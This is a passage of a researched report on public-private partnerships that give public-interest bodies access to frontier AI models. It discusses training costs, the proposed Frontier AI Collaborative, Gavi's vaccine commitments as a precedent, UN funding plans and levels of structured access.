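# Public-private partnerships that give public-interest bodies access to frontier AI models

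## Why public-interest bodies depend on private developers for frontier AI

In a public-private partnership for access to frontier AI, a company that controls one of the most capable AI models supplies it to government agencies, universities, health services, charities or international organisations on terms other than an ordinary commercial sale. These institutions want the models for public purposes, but hardly any of them could build one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international partnership of this type, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it. By 2025 and 2026, companies and governments were running various programmes of their own.

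### What a frontier model is and who owns the leading ones

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software, translate a leaflet or work through a problem in chemistry. There is no official list of frontier models, but Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the industry, has counted a model as frontier if, at its release, it ranked in the top ten for the computing power used in training. Models don't stay at the frontier for long. In 2023 Ho and colleagues remarked that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

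A frontier model's developer is the company that trains and controls it. Training means running vast amounts of text and other data through specialised chips while software adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output improves. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. For that reason, most leading developers keep their weights private and sell use of the model through a chat website or an API. An API is an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model, which stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of 95 notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey.

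In late 2026 the leading models include Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI. Google, Meta and SpaceX each own another of the top developers. Every model that has led Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. Universities have almost stopped producing notable models. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 87 from industry and one from academia.

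"Private" here means not owned by the state, so it includes companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a trust, with financially disinterested trustees, that can elect a majority of the board. These arrangements do not give a hospital or a ministry the right to use the company's model.

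### Why a university or a ministry cannot build its own

Training a single frontier model cost roughly half a billion dollars in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, based on about 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at a rental price of around $2 an hour. The estimate relies on vague public statements from xAI and could be far off. The upward trend in costs is clearer. Epoch AI found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year across 45 frontier models. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to show that the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which is about a doubling each year.

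At the three companies that Epoch AI compared, the final training run took less than half of the computing budget for research and development, because developers run many experiments before they commit to a final design. They also have to pay for serving customers. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, and the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

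University research budgets are far smaller than the cost of training a frontier model. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (AI chips) at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. OpenAI, by comparison, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 GPUs at the end of 2025. Among 57 American computing departments that award doctorates, one at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on all its research, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Governments do lend researchers computing power, but they spread it widely. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and each team's share was enough for experiments or teaching but not for training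 a frontier model.

Public laboratories used to own the largest computing clusters. In June 2022 the most expensive cluster on Epoch AI's list was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which reportedly cost $200 million. Three years later the most expensive was xAI's Colossus, with more than $7 billion of hardware. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

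OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, and a public body could in principle rent chips too. The top developers do not yet use most of the world's AI chips, though Epoch AI expects their share to grow. But a public body lacks the money to rent on the scale these companies do and the revenue to do it again the following year. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop that keeps the incumbents ahead. Computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments finance the next round of computing power.

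A rich state's dependence is harder to explain, since it can afford half a billion dollars. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, on a cluster worth $20.6 billion. They estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. They concluded that a mid-sized country might pay for one model but could not keep up with the frontier year after year. This supports their proposal that a group of such countries build jointly, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty of going alone, but later spending figures do not contradict them.

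### Who wants access, and for what

A public-interest body is a government agency, university, health service, charity, international organisation or similar institution that acts for a public purpose and not for profit. These bodies have very different needs. A government agency might have a model search the software of a water or power network for security flaws, one of the protective uses that Ho and colleagues mention. A university laboratory may want to test a developer's claims about safety, which requires access to the model itself, not only its answers. A health service could use a model to summarise a long patient record, with a doctor checking the summary. A housing charity could translate legal advice into the languages its clients speak, and a local council could use the same model to sort planning objections by subject. An international relief organisation might use a model after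 an earthquake to help it get through thousands of field reports in a few days.

### Three gaps in the market

Developers already sell to public-interest bodies, but Ho and colleagues gave three reasons why ordinary sales might still leave some of them poorly supplied.

A company designs its product for the customers it expects to pay, so the product may reflect the wrong values for another society, handle its languages poorly or run badly in its conditions. A rural clinic gets little from a model that writes excellent notes in English if its nurses and patients speak another language.

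Developers also set the price, and the most profitable price may not spread the benefits widely or fairly. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) estimated that moderate API use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, cost about $18 a month. This assumed a million tokens in and a million out (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The $18 was a small fraction of average monthly income in the United States, but about 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. At that rate, the same use by 10,000 nurses would cost an institution about $180,000 a month.

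The remaining gap is depth of access. Rivals can train an imitation of a model on its answers, so developers have a commercial reason to limit what outsiders can see and do through an API. The same limits stop researchers from examining how the model works or adapting it thoroughly to a neglected disease. Secrecy has increased since 2023. Stanford HAI found that the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 withheld the training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest models. As *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out, academics may be formally free to study these systems but lack the material means, or may depend for access on the firms they are evaluating.

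All three points were arguments about what could happen, and Ho and colleagues measured none of them. Several team members worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would be likely suppliers to any such partnership. The later evidence is strongest on depth and mixed on price.

### The case that markets will do the job

Dennis and colleagues favour some forms of sharing, but they take seriously the objection that special arrangements for access are a waste of effort if AI becomes cheap and spreads by itself. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are available in most countries, and developers offer free consumer versions. OpenAI serves around one billion people. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published, and hardly anyone needs to train a model to benefit from one.

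Falling prices also support the objection. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the yearly fall on other tests ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Martindale (2026) reported in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models deliver 90 per cent of the capability of the flagships at a sixth of the cost. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. A charity that needs translation or a council with letters to sort can probably buy what it needs at an ordinary price, or wait a few months and run it for less.

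But the steep price falls are for a fixed level of performance, which soon stops being the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the price of a given level drops remarkably fast, but also finds that much of the progress on advanced tests came from more expensive models. Some users cannot comfortably wait four months, such as a security team looking for software flaws before an attacker finds them. Free service also depends on the developer's spare capacity. Google restricted free access to Gemini 3 after demand surged in November 2025 (Tech Brew, 2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI have rationed use by their customers. A free chat account is also a product for one person, so a hospital that wants to connect a model to its records needs another kind of access.

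Cheaper tokens also don't help researchers who need to see inside a closed model, and they help only indirectly when a product is designed for other people's languages. Some models are not on general sale because the developer keeps them for itself or for selected partners. The market argument is therefore persuasive for everyday tasks that need only last year's capabilities, but weak for tasks that need the newest model or more than its outputs. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and those people need that before they need cheaper models or a partnership over models.

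### What makes an arrangement a partnership

In a public-private partnership, public bodies and companies share the cost, the work or the risk of providing something to the public, usually over several years. Ho and colleagues cite Gavi, the vaccine alliance, as their precedent. Gavi funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies to supply vaccination programmes in low-income countries. In an access partnership, the developer provides the model, and the public-interest body may bring money, expert users, or knowledge the developer lacks about a problem.

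| Arrangement | What the public-interest body gets | Who controls the model | Why the developer takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | The standard product at the commercial price | The developer | Revenue |
| Access partnership | Use on special terms, such as a lower price, deeper or earlier access, or help with putting the model to work | Usually the developer, within limits it has accepted | Its own choice |
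| Regulation | Legal protection or information, seldom the model itself | The developer, under legal duties | The law compels it |
| Publicly owned model | The model, including its weights | The public owner | It need not take part |

Partnerships can be hard to distinguish from ordinary purchases, because large customers of every sort negotiate discounts. A fair test is whether the developer has given the recipients something because of their public purpose that a company of the same size would not get. The developer may benefit too. Dennis and colleagues observe that sharing schemes can help AI companies establish themselves in new markets. The difference from regulation matters more, because a partnership requires the developer's consent, and a developer that can decline to join can often leave as well. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the provider of a closed model can restrict, degrade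 or end a service on which a foreign state has come to rely. School systems and hospitals are at least as exposed.

Any access partnership therefore has to settle some practical questions:

- What does the developer supply: chat accounts, use of an API, the weights, or staff time and training as well?
- Who pays, and for how long?
- Which bodies get in, and who chooses between them?
- Who can stop the supply, and with how much notice?
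- On what terms may recipients use the model, including what happens to the data they send and what researchers may publish?
- Who answers to the public if the model does harm, or if the promised benefit never comes?

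## The proposal for a Frontier AI Collaborative

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues sketched answers to some of these questions when they described four international institutions that might help manage advanced AI. The Frontier AI Collaborative was the one that dealt with access. The others were a commission to build scientific agreement about AI's opportunities and risks, an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and a joint project for safety research.

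The paper has eleven authors. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, where Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was an independent contractor. The rest held posts at universities and research institutes, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal at Oxford. The company authors were well placed to know what a developer could deliver. The design favours buying from industry over competing with it. This suits their employers, which are likely suppliers, but the cost of training models is also a good reason for it.

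### How the Collaborative would work

Ho and colleagues proposed a partnership that would draw on technology and capacity that companies already had. Its work would run roughly as follows:

1. Member states and international development programmes pool their money.
2. The Collaborative contracts with a frontier developer for access to a model, or pays for the development of something the market does not supply, such as a system that handles a neglected language well.
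3. It sets prices that recipients in poorer countries can afford.
4. Local businesses, charities and governments help it to find out what people need and what stops them from using AI.
5. It pays for education and infrastructure so that recipients can put the technology to work.

Ho and colleagues expected pooling to achieve these things faster than separate efforts, partly because it would bring together safety specialists, who were very scarce. They left open whether the Collaborative should also build frontier models. Their summary of its functions marks distributing AI as a "yes" and developing it as a "maybe". A Collaborative that trained its own model would control it, but would face the recurring costs that deter single states.

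The proposal does not include a budget, voting rules or a method for choosing between applicants. Ho and colleagues did not settle whether a new organisation or an existing one should do the work. They were comparing possible institutions, and a government could not have set one up from their description alone.

### Spreading benefits and sharing control

The Collaborative could pursue either of two aims, which call for rather different organisations. The first is to spread benefits by supplying people whom the market serves badly because of price, language or limits on access. The Collaborative would succeed if those people became healthier, better educated or better off, and it would naturally serve those with the greatest need first.

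The other aim, which Ho and colleagues call more speculative, is to provide a legitimate international route to powerful AI. A country might earn membership by joining a governance regime, for example by agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict its military use. A neutral coalition with strong AI might also reduce the pressure on rival states to race, because falling behind would matter less. Experts could use the Collaborative's models to start studying early the threats that other AI systems were likely to pose. They could also repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, counter disinformation, or check whether developers were obeying the rules. Ho and colleagues thought such protection would matter most if training became so cheap that many groups could produce dangerous models.

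These aims can conflict. A rural clinic has a claim to help because its patients are poor, whatever treaties its government has signed. If access is a reward for joining a governance regime, the clinic goes without when its government refuses to join. The two aims may also require different technology. A clinic can do a lot with a cheap model that is good at translation, whereas a security team defending a power network wants the strongest model available.

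The reward works only if members get something that other states cannot easily get for themselves. This was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A state that stays outside therefore gives up only a short lead in general capability. Membership would be more attractive if it included models that developers withhold from general sale, or money and engineers as well.

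*Sharing the AI Windfall* develops the idea from the United States government's point of view. The government might offer other states monitored access to private cutting-edge models if they joined a coalition on safe AI development. The essay distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, though its author admits the distinction is fuzzy. Giving hospitals and schools monitored access is mostly a way of sharing benefits. A neutral coalition strong enough to stabilize a race between great powers would need a share of the power, which the leading states have much less reason to give it.

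### What the proposal's authors doubted

Ho and colleagues were not confident that the Collaborative would succeed at either aim. They expected that helping underserved people with AI would be hard, because the obstacles "run much deeper than access alone". A Collaborative would have to understand its members' needs, train people, build infrastructure and support local businesses, all at substantial cost. They questioned whether this would compare well with other ways of spending development money. A donor with $100 million might do more good by funding clean water or teachers' salaries.

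They also worried about dual-use technology, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. To spread benefits widely, the Collaborative must let many people use its models, which gives outsiders more chances to imitate a model from its answers or steal its weights. Protective uses are the hardest case, because a model that can find flaws in a power network's software for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

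As remedies, Ho and colleagues proposed a clear mandate, members who understood the risks, and tight control over the movement of model weights. The Collaborative might also have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that had joined a governance regime. Each of these measures would make the Collaborative safer but reduce the number of people it could serve. Ho and colleagues concluded that the Collaborative might be a viable way to spread the benefits of AI, but that its viability as a legitimately controlled source of powerful AI was unclear.

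### The institutions it borrows from

Three existing organisations served as models. Gavi pools money from governments and foundations to buy vaccines, with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, as its purchasing agent. In this arrangement, called pooled purchasing, one buyer acts for many recipients to get better prices and terms. World Pharmaceuticals' *UNICEF and Gavi to widen affordable malaria vaccine access* reports that the two organisations recently agreed a price of $2.99 a dose for a malaria vaccine, which they expect to save up to $90 million, enough for more than 30 million extra doses.

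The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria finances treatment and prevention on a similar principle. The Global Fund (2025) reported that its partnership had raised the number of people on HIV treatment to 25.6 million, so pooled money can support a service on a very large scale. But it also warned that declining international funding endangered that work. A Collaborative that relied on donations would face the same risk. Both health funds have also drawn criticism for their governance.

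The third model is the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. This uranium can fuel a power station but cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. A member state whose normal supply has failed can buy from the reserve if it meets conditions that include IAEA inspection. States therefore have less reason to build enrichment plants, which could also produce material for weapons. Similarly, a state that trusted the Collaborative to keep supplying it might feel less need to develop frontier AI itself.

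Ho and colleagues also mention the Atomic Development Authority, a body proposed after the Second World War to take control of dangerous nuclear technology. The rival powers never agreed to create it, which is a bad sign for the Collaborative's more ambitious aim.

### How Gavi's vaccine commitment worked

Gavi's best-known contract is its advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against the leading cause of pneumonia. In an advance market commitment, donors promise, before a product is on sale, to pay for it if it meets a standard and people want it.

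The promise is meant to solve what economists call a hold-up problem. A vaccine factory built for low-income countries cannot easily be used for anything else. Once it is built, buyers can push the price down to little more than the running cost. A company that foresees this will not build it. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) modelled this bargain between a donor and a supplier, and explained the commitment as a way to fix the reward before the supplier invests.

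Six donors promised $1.5 billion for the pneumococcal vaccine. Gavi's *How it works* sets out the steps. The World Bank held the donors' payments, Gavi forecast demand, and UNICEF invited offers from manufacturers. An independent committee checked that each vaccine met a published specification. Each manufacturer then committed to supply part of the annual target of 200 million doses for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi paid this long-run price, known as the tail price, with a contribution from the recipient countries.

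In return, each manufacturer received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to the doses it promised. In Gavi's example, a company that offers 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, is entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. This is paid as an extra $3.50 a dose on about a fifth of its doses, which earn $7 each. Over ten years the company would supply 500 million doses and receive $1.75 billion at the tail price plus the $375 million, an average of $4.25 a dose. The higher early payments help cover the cost of the factory, and the company has to keep supplying at the lower price afterwards.

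The contracts followed this formula. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* records that in March 2010 GlaxoSmithKline promised 30 million doses a year, 15 per cent of the target, which earned it $225 million of the fund. Pfizer signed for the same amount on the same day. UNICEF held back some of the demand so that later suppliers could compete for it, and the tail price fell in stages. In June 2020 the Serum Institute of India entered with 10 million doses a year, a $75 million share and a tail price of $2. According to Gavi (2020), this tail price was 43 per cent below the initial one.

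*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reported that companies had developed three vaccines, which had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer was one of the economists who had promoted the idea. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of published reviews of the paper, recommended further checks on how robust its estimates were. The 700,000 figure is an estimate of the vaccines' effect and does not show how many of the children saved would have died if donors had bought the same vaccines through ordinary contracts.

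The commitment appears to have done more for supply than for invention. The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020) notes that the GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer vaccines were about to enter the market when the scheme began. The two companies received about 94 per cent of the money allocated by June 2020. The arrival of a third supplier at $2 is better evidence that a patient buyer can bring prices down. In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) compared the scheme with similar contracts in the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines and judged such commitments very promising, but in need of other measures alongside them.

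### A hypothetical contract for AI use

The following example is invented, and its prices only illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the Collaborative wants an assistant that helps nurses write patient notes and translate instructions in twenty languages that current models handle poorly, and expects one million nurses to use it. Donors promise $24 million, and developers can bid to serve some of these nurses for five years at no more than $2 per nurse per month.

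An independent panel would first test each assistant in all twenty languages, as the vaccine committee checked each vaccine against its specification. If a developer passed the test and offered to serve 250,000 nurses, a quarter of the total, it would be entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $6 million. During the first year, it would receive this money as an extra $2 a month for each nurse, on top of the $2 base price. After that, it would receive only the base price. Health ministries would pay part of the base price, and the Collaborative would pay the rest.

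| Term | Gavi's worked example | Hypothetical AI contract |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' fund | $1.5 billion | $24 million |
| Total demand | 200 million doses a year | 1 million nurses |
| Length of commitment | 10 years | 5 years |
| Highest long-run price | $3.50 a dose | $2 per nurse per month |
| One supplier's offer | 50 million doses a year (25%) | 250,000 nurses (25%) |
| That supplier's share of the fund | $375 million | $6 million |
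| How it receives the share | An extra $3.50 on about a fifth of doses | An extra $2 a month in the first of five years |
| Average price over the contract | $4.25 a dose | $2.40 per nurse per month |

The developer would receive $36 million if all 250,000 nurses used the assistant for the full five years, and $3.6 million if only a tenth of them did. Payment by use gives the developer a reason to make something nurses want, which a grant paid in advance does not. It also gives the developer a reason to inflate the figures. The contract would have to define use carefully, because a nurse who opens the assistant once a month and closes it again should not count as a user.

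The Collaborative could copy UNICEF's tactic of holding back part of the demand for later bidders. A company running an open-weight model might then enter late at a lower price, as the Serum Institute did with vaccines.

### Where the comparison with vaccines breaks down

If a model stays on a developer's computers, the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can end the Collaborative's access to it. Vaccine doses belong to the buyer once they are delivered, so a clinic can still use them if the manufacturer withdraws from the scheme. The Collaborative also can't stockpile access to a model the way the IAEA stockpiles uranium. It could hold a model's weights in reserve, but only if the developer agreed to hand them over or had already published them.

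Models also go out of date much faster than vaccines. A vaccine that worked in 2010 still protected children in 2020, so a ten-year contract for the same product made sense, but nobody would want one for a 2026 frontier model. The lowest tail price for pneumococcal vaccine fell by 43 per cent in ten years, while the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls nine-fold in one year at the slow end of the range Epoch AI measured. At that rate, work worth $2 at the start of the hypothetical contract would cost about 22 cents a year later, and a fixed price could leave the Collaborative paying far more than an ordinary customer. A sensible contract would tie the price to the developer's commercial rate and let newer models replace older ones after a fresh test in each language.

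The hold-up problem is weaker for AI as well. Paying customers in rich countries already finance general-purpose models, and the computers that serve a nurse in Malawi can serve a law firm in London an hour later. A developer therefore risks little by taking on poorer customers, and a donor has little reason to reward it for a model it would have built anyway. The risk returns when a developer must spend money on something with no other market, such as collecting speech in a small language or testing medical advice against local practice. Kremer and colleagues found that the best design depends heavily on how far a product is through development. This suggests using an advance commitment for AI work that developers have not yet done, and plain pooled purchasing for models already on sale.

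Dual use is another difference between AI models and vaccines. More vaccination is nearly always better, because it protects the people who receive it and often those around them. A Collaborative could not simply measure success by how many people use a general-purpose model, since some of them might use it to attack others. The fuel bank is a closer parallel, but uranium is easier to control than software because it comes in a grade unsuitable for weapons, inspectors can weigh it, and nobody can copy it. The nearest equivalent in AI is structured access, which lets people use a model through a controlled channel without giving them its weights.

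Vaccines are therefore a good guide to how a group of poorer countries might bargain with a few large companies, but not to how long a contract should last or who should be allowed to use the product.

### Later proposals for sharing access

In 2025, Dennis and colleagues asked more broadly how countries could share the benefits of AI. They compared three approaches: sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, or the money earned from AI. The Collaborative mainly fits the second approach.

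Within that approach, Dennis and colleagues discussed public subsidies, models that are cheaper to run, and differential pricing, under which a developer charges less in poorer countries. A standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Some cloud and streaming companies already vary their prices by country, but users can disguise their location to get the cheaper rate, and Dennis and colleagues noted reports that some leading AI developers were operating at a loss. As an example of subsidies, they cited the Export-Import Bank of the United States, which had approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

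Dennis and colleagues' closest proposal to the Collaborative is a global fund for AI applications in areas such as health, education and farming, with commitments from developers, leading AI states or philanthropists. They also suggest prizes and advance market commitments. These tools would pay for narrow-purpose applications, which carry less risk of misuse than access to a general-purpose model. They think governments and companies could start such projects immediately, while negotiations over more ambitious schemes continue.

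They identify five challenges for any scheme of this kind. The possibility that markets will make it redundant came up in the previous section. The others bear directly on the design of a Collaborative:

- **It may be intractable.** Several governments and companies would have to take costly steps that run against their own interests. Only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023, so poorer countries have reason to distrust a new promise.
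- **It may increase risks.** More people could misuse powerful systems, and some forms of access are practically impossible to reverse. Sharing the means to develop AI could also add to the competitive pressure on companies to skimp on safety tests.
- **Geopolitical goals may limit it.** States already restrict exports of advanced chips, and they will be least willing to share AI when it matters most to their security.
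- **It may become a tool of coercion.** A state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could wait until another country's public services relied on its AI and threaten to cut them off.

A serious objection to using membership as a reward is that it could be used to coerce governments. If access is valuable enough to persuade a government to sign one agreement, the threat of losing it is enough to make that government sign later agreements it dislikes. Dennis and colleagues draw a comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which improved security but also created a lasting inequality between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. A Collaborative could reduce the danger by guaranteeing members access for a fixed period, regardless of political disagreements among them. It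 could keep that promise only if its suppliers, and the governments that regulate them, were also bound by it.

Dennis and colleagues observe that recipients may prefer cash to a gift of AI of equal value, because they can spend cash on whatever they need most. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, reply in effect that technology has advantages over overseas aid, which often comes with conditions and distortions. They cite mobile phones, which helped poor people earn a living and improved education and public health in low-income countries. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, on grounds that include human rights and the shared history of knowledge on which every invention draws. They concede, however, that AI in many of its standard uses is not yet necessary for securing human rights, and they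 offer no detailed plan for distributing it. Their argument gives rich states and companies a reason to share something, but it does not show that a Collaborative is the best way to do so.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues tried to combine distribution and safety in one scheme in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in December 2025. Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building the capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The framework also sets out what countries need to have in place before they can take part. Ho and colleagues treated the spread of dangerous technology as a challenge for the Collaborative, whereas Adan and colleagues include safety in the definition of benefit sharing. This gives the problem its proper weight, but someone still has to decide which models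 are safe to share and with whom.

### The United Nations' plans for a fund

The proposal that has gone furthest politically came from the United Nations. In September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". Member states then asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for ideas on how voluntary contributions could pay for AI capacity in poorer countries. He responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025).

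The United Nations report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. For countries in the bottom tier, the goal is a minimum of computing power, data and skills, and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. Many also lack a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had none. For countries in the lowest two tiers, the report recommends a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services, as probably the most workable start. Taxes, aid or philanthropy would pay for it, because private investors could not expect a sufficient return.

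Such a fund would spend its money mainly on local capacity. The United Nations report notes that proprietary models often carry substantial licence fees, and it presents open-source and shared models as the way for poorer countries to save time and money. Ho and colleagues also wanted their Collaborative to build capacity, but its distinctive role was to deal with frontier developers. A UN fund might enable a health ministry to adapt an open-weight model on its own computers without giving it access to the newest closed model.

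At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for $3 billion for the fund, as reported in UN News' *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (2026). According to UN India, the money would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". Guterres said the amount was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. The sum is twice the size of Gavi's pneumococcal commitment. Spent entirely on API access at the early-2025 price of $18 a month for moderate use, it would cover about 14 million people for a year.

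In July 2026, five months after Guterres had named the target, the fund was still a proposal. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Shanghai that month that he would soon present recommendations for it. A related network for training and exchange had advanced further, with more than 20 countries nominating centres for it. In November, participants at a summit in Barbados made a narrower proposal for shared regional pools of AI chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly provide them. This public-private partnership would give countries access to computing power, but they would still have to obtain a model to run on the chips.

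The politics are difficult. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two months later a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. The vote did not decide whether the fund would go ahead, but both the fund and a Collaborative would need help from the objectors, who include the leading developers' home country and some of the governments best able to pay.

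China is building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that it began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. Ho and colleagues had in mind a neutral coalition, but this group is led by one of the two main AI powers. Two rival blocs offering AI to friendly countries would be closer to the race that Ho and colleagues hoped to ease.

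### Whether a Collaborative exists yet

Nothing like the Frontier AI Collaborative exists as of early December 2026. No international body pools its members' money to buy frontier models from developers and distributes access to public-interest bodies across many countries. Nor has any group of states offered access to such models as a reward for joining an AI safety regime.

Some of the reasons were visible in 2023. The scheme needs rich states to pay and developers to agree, and it has to persuade both that the models will not reach people who would misuse them. Cheaper models have since weakened the case for an elaborate organisation to supply everyday AI, though a joint buyer could still ask developers for things that a single ministry could not. Developers and governments have set up separate programmes, so a university or health service that wants special terms usually has to get them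 from one company at a time or through its own government.

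## Levels of access, from chat accounts to model weights

A developer can give a public body a login to a website, a connection that lets the body's software use the model, or a file of the model's weights to run on the public body's own computers. The choice determines what the public body can build with the model and how much it depends on the developer afterwards.

A hypothetical network of twelve public hospitals wants a model to read long patient records and draft about 5,000 summaries a day, which doctors would check before using. The network could seek access at any of seven levels.

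| Level | What the public body gets | What the developer still sees and controls | What could leak or be copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat accounts | A finished product for individual staff | Conversations, within the limits of its contract; the model and its features | Whatever staff type in |
| API | A model that the body's own software can use | Requests and answers, within the limits of its contract; the model and the rules of use | Records sent to the model; the model's abilities, through imitation of its answers |
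| Fine-tuning | A version adapted to the body's own examples | The training examples and the adapted model | Details the model has memorised; ways round its safeguards |
| Government or national cloud | A copy in a data centre that meets the government's security rules | The versions it supplies and the licence; often not the requests | The weights, through an extra site and its staff |
| Pre-release testing | An unreleased version, sometimes without safeguards | The timing and usually the computers | Product plans; dangerous abilities |
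| Inspection of internals | Measurements from inside the model | The weights, and often what inspectors may publish | Trade secrets; in extreme cases the weights |
| Possession of the weights | The model itself | Only the terms of the licence | Everything |

The levels cannot be strictly ranked from least to most access. For example, a government tester may get a model months before the public but only be able to ask it questions.

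### Structured access

Every level except possession of the weights is a form of structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described this as an emerging alternative to publishing a model, in which the developer lets people use the model under controls without giving them a copy. Some controls limit what people do with the model, and others stop them from altering or rebuilding it to escape those limits. Limits on use can be built into the model or applied when deciding who gets access. For example, a developer that wanted to keep its language model out of medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet applicants and reject anyone with that purpose.

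Shevlane's argument rests on a trained model being both a file that people can copy and a tool they can use. Someone who has the file can remove the safeguards through further training, and the developer can't take it back. Withholding part of the file is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from the chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot produced nothing until users found substitute code online, and then they had all of it. If the model stays in the cloud, the developer can let people use it without giving them the file, watch for abuse, and withdraw a capability that proves harmful.

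This gives developers a great deal of power over their users. Shevlane replied that governments could regulate decisions about access, or that developers could hand those decisions to others. In most of the arrangements below, the developer still makes these decisions.

### Chat accounts and APIs

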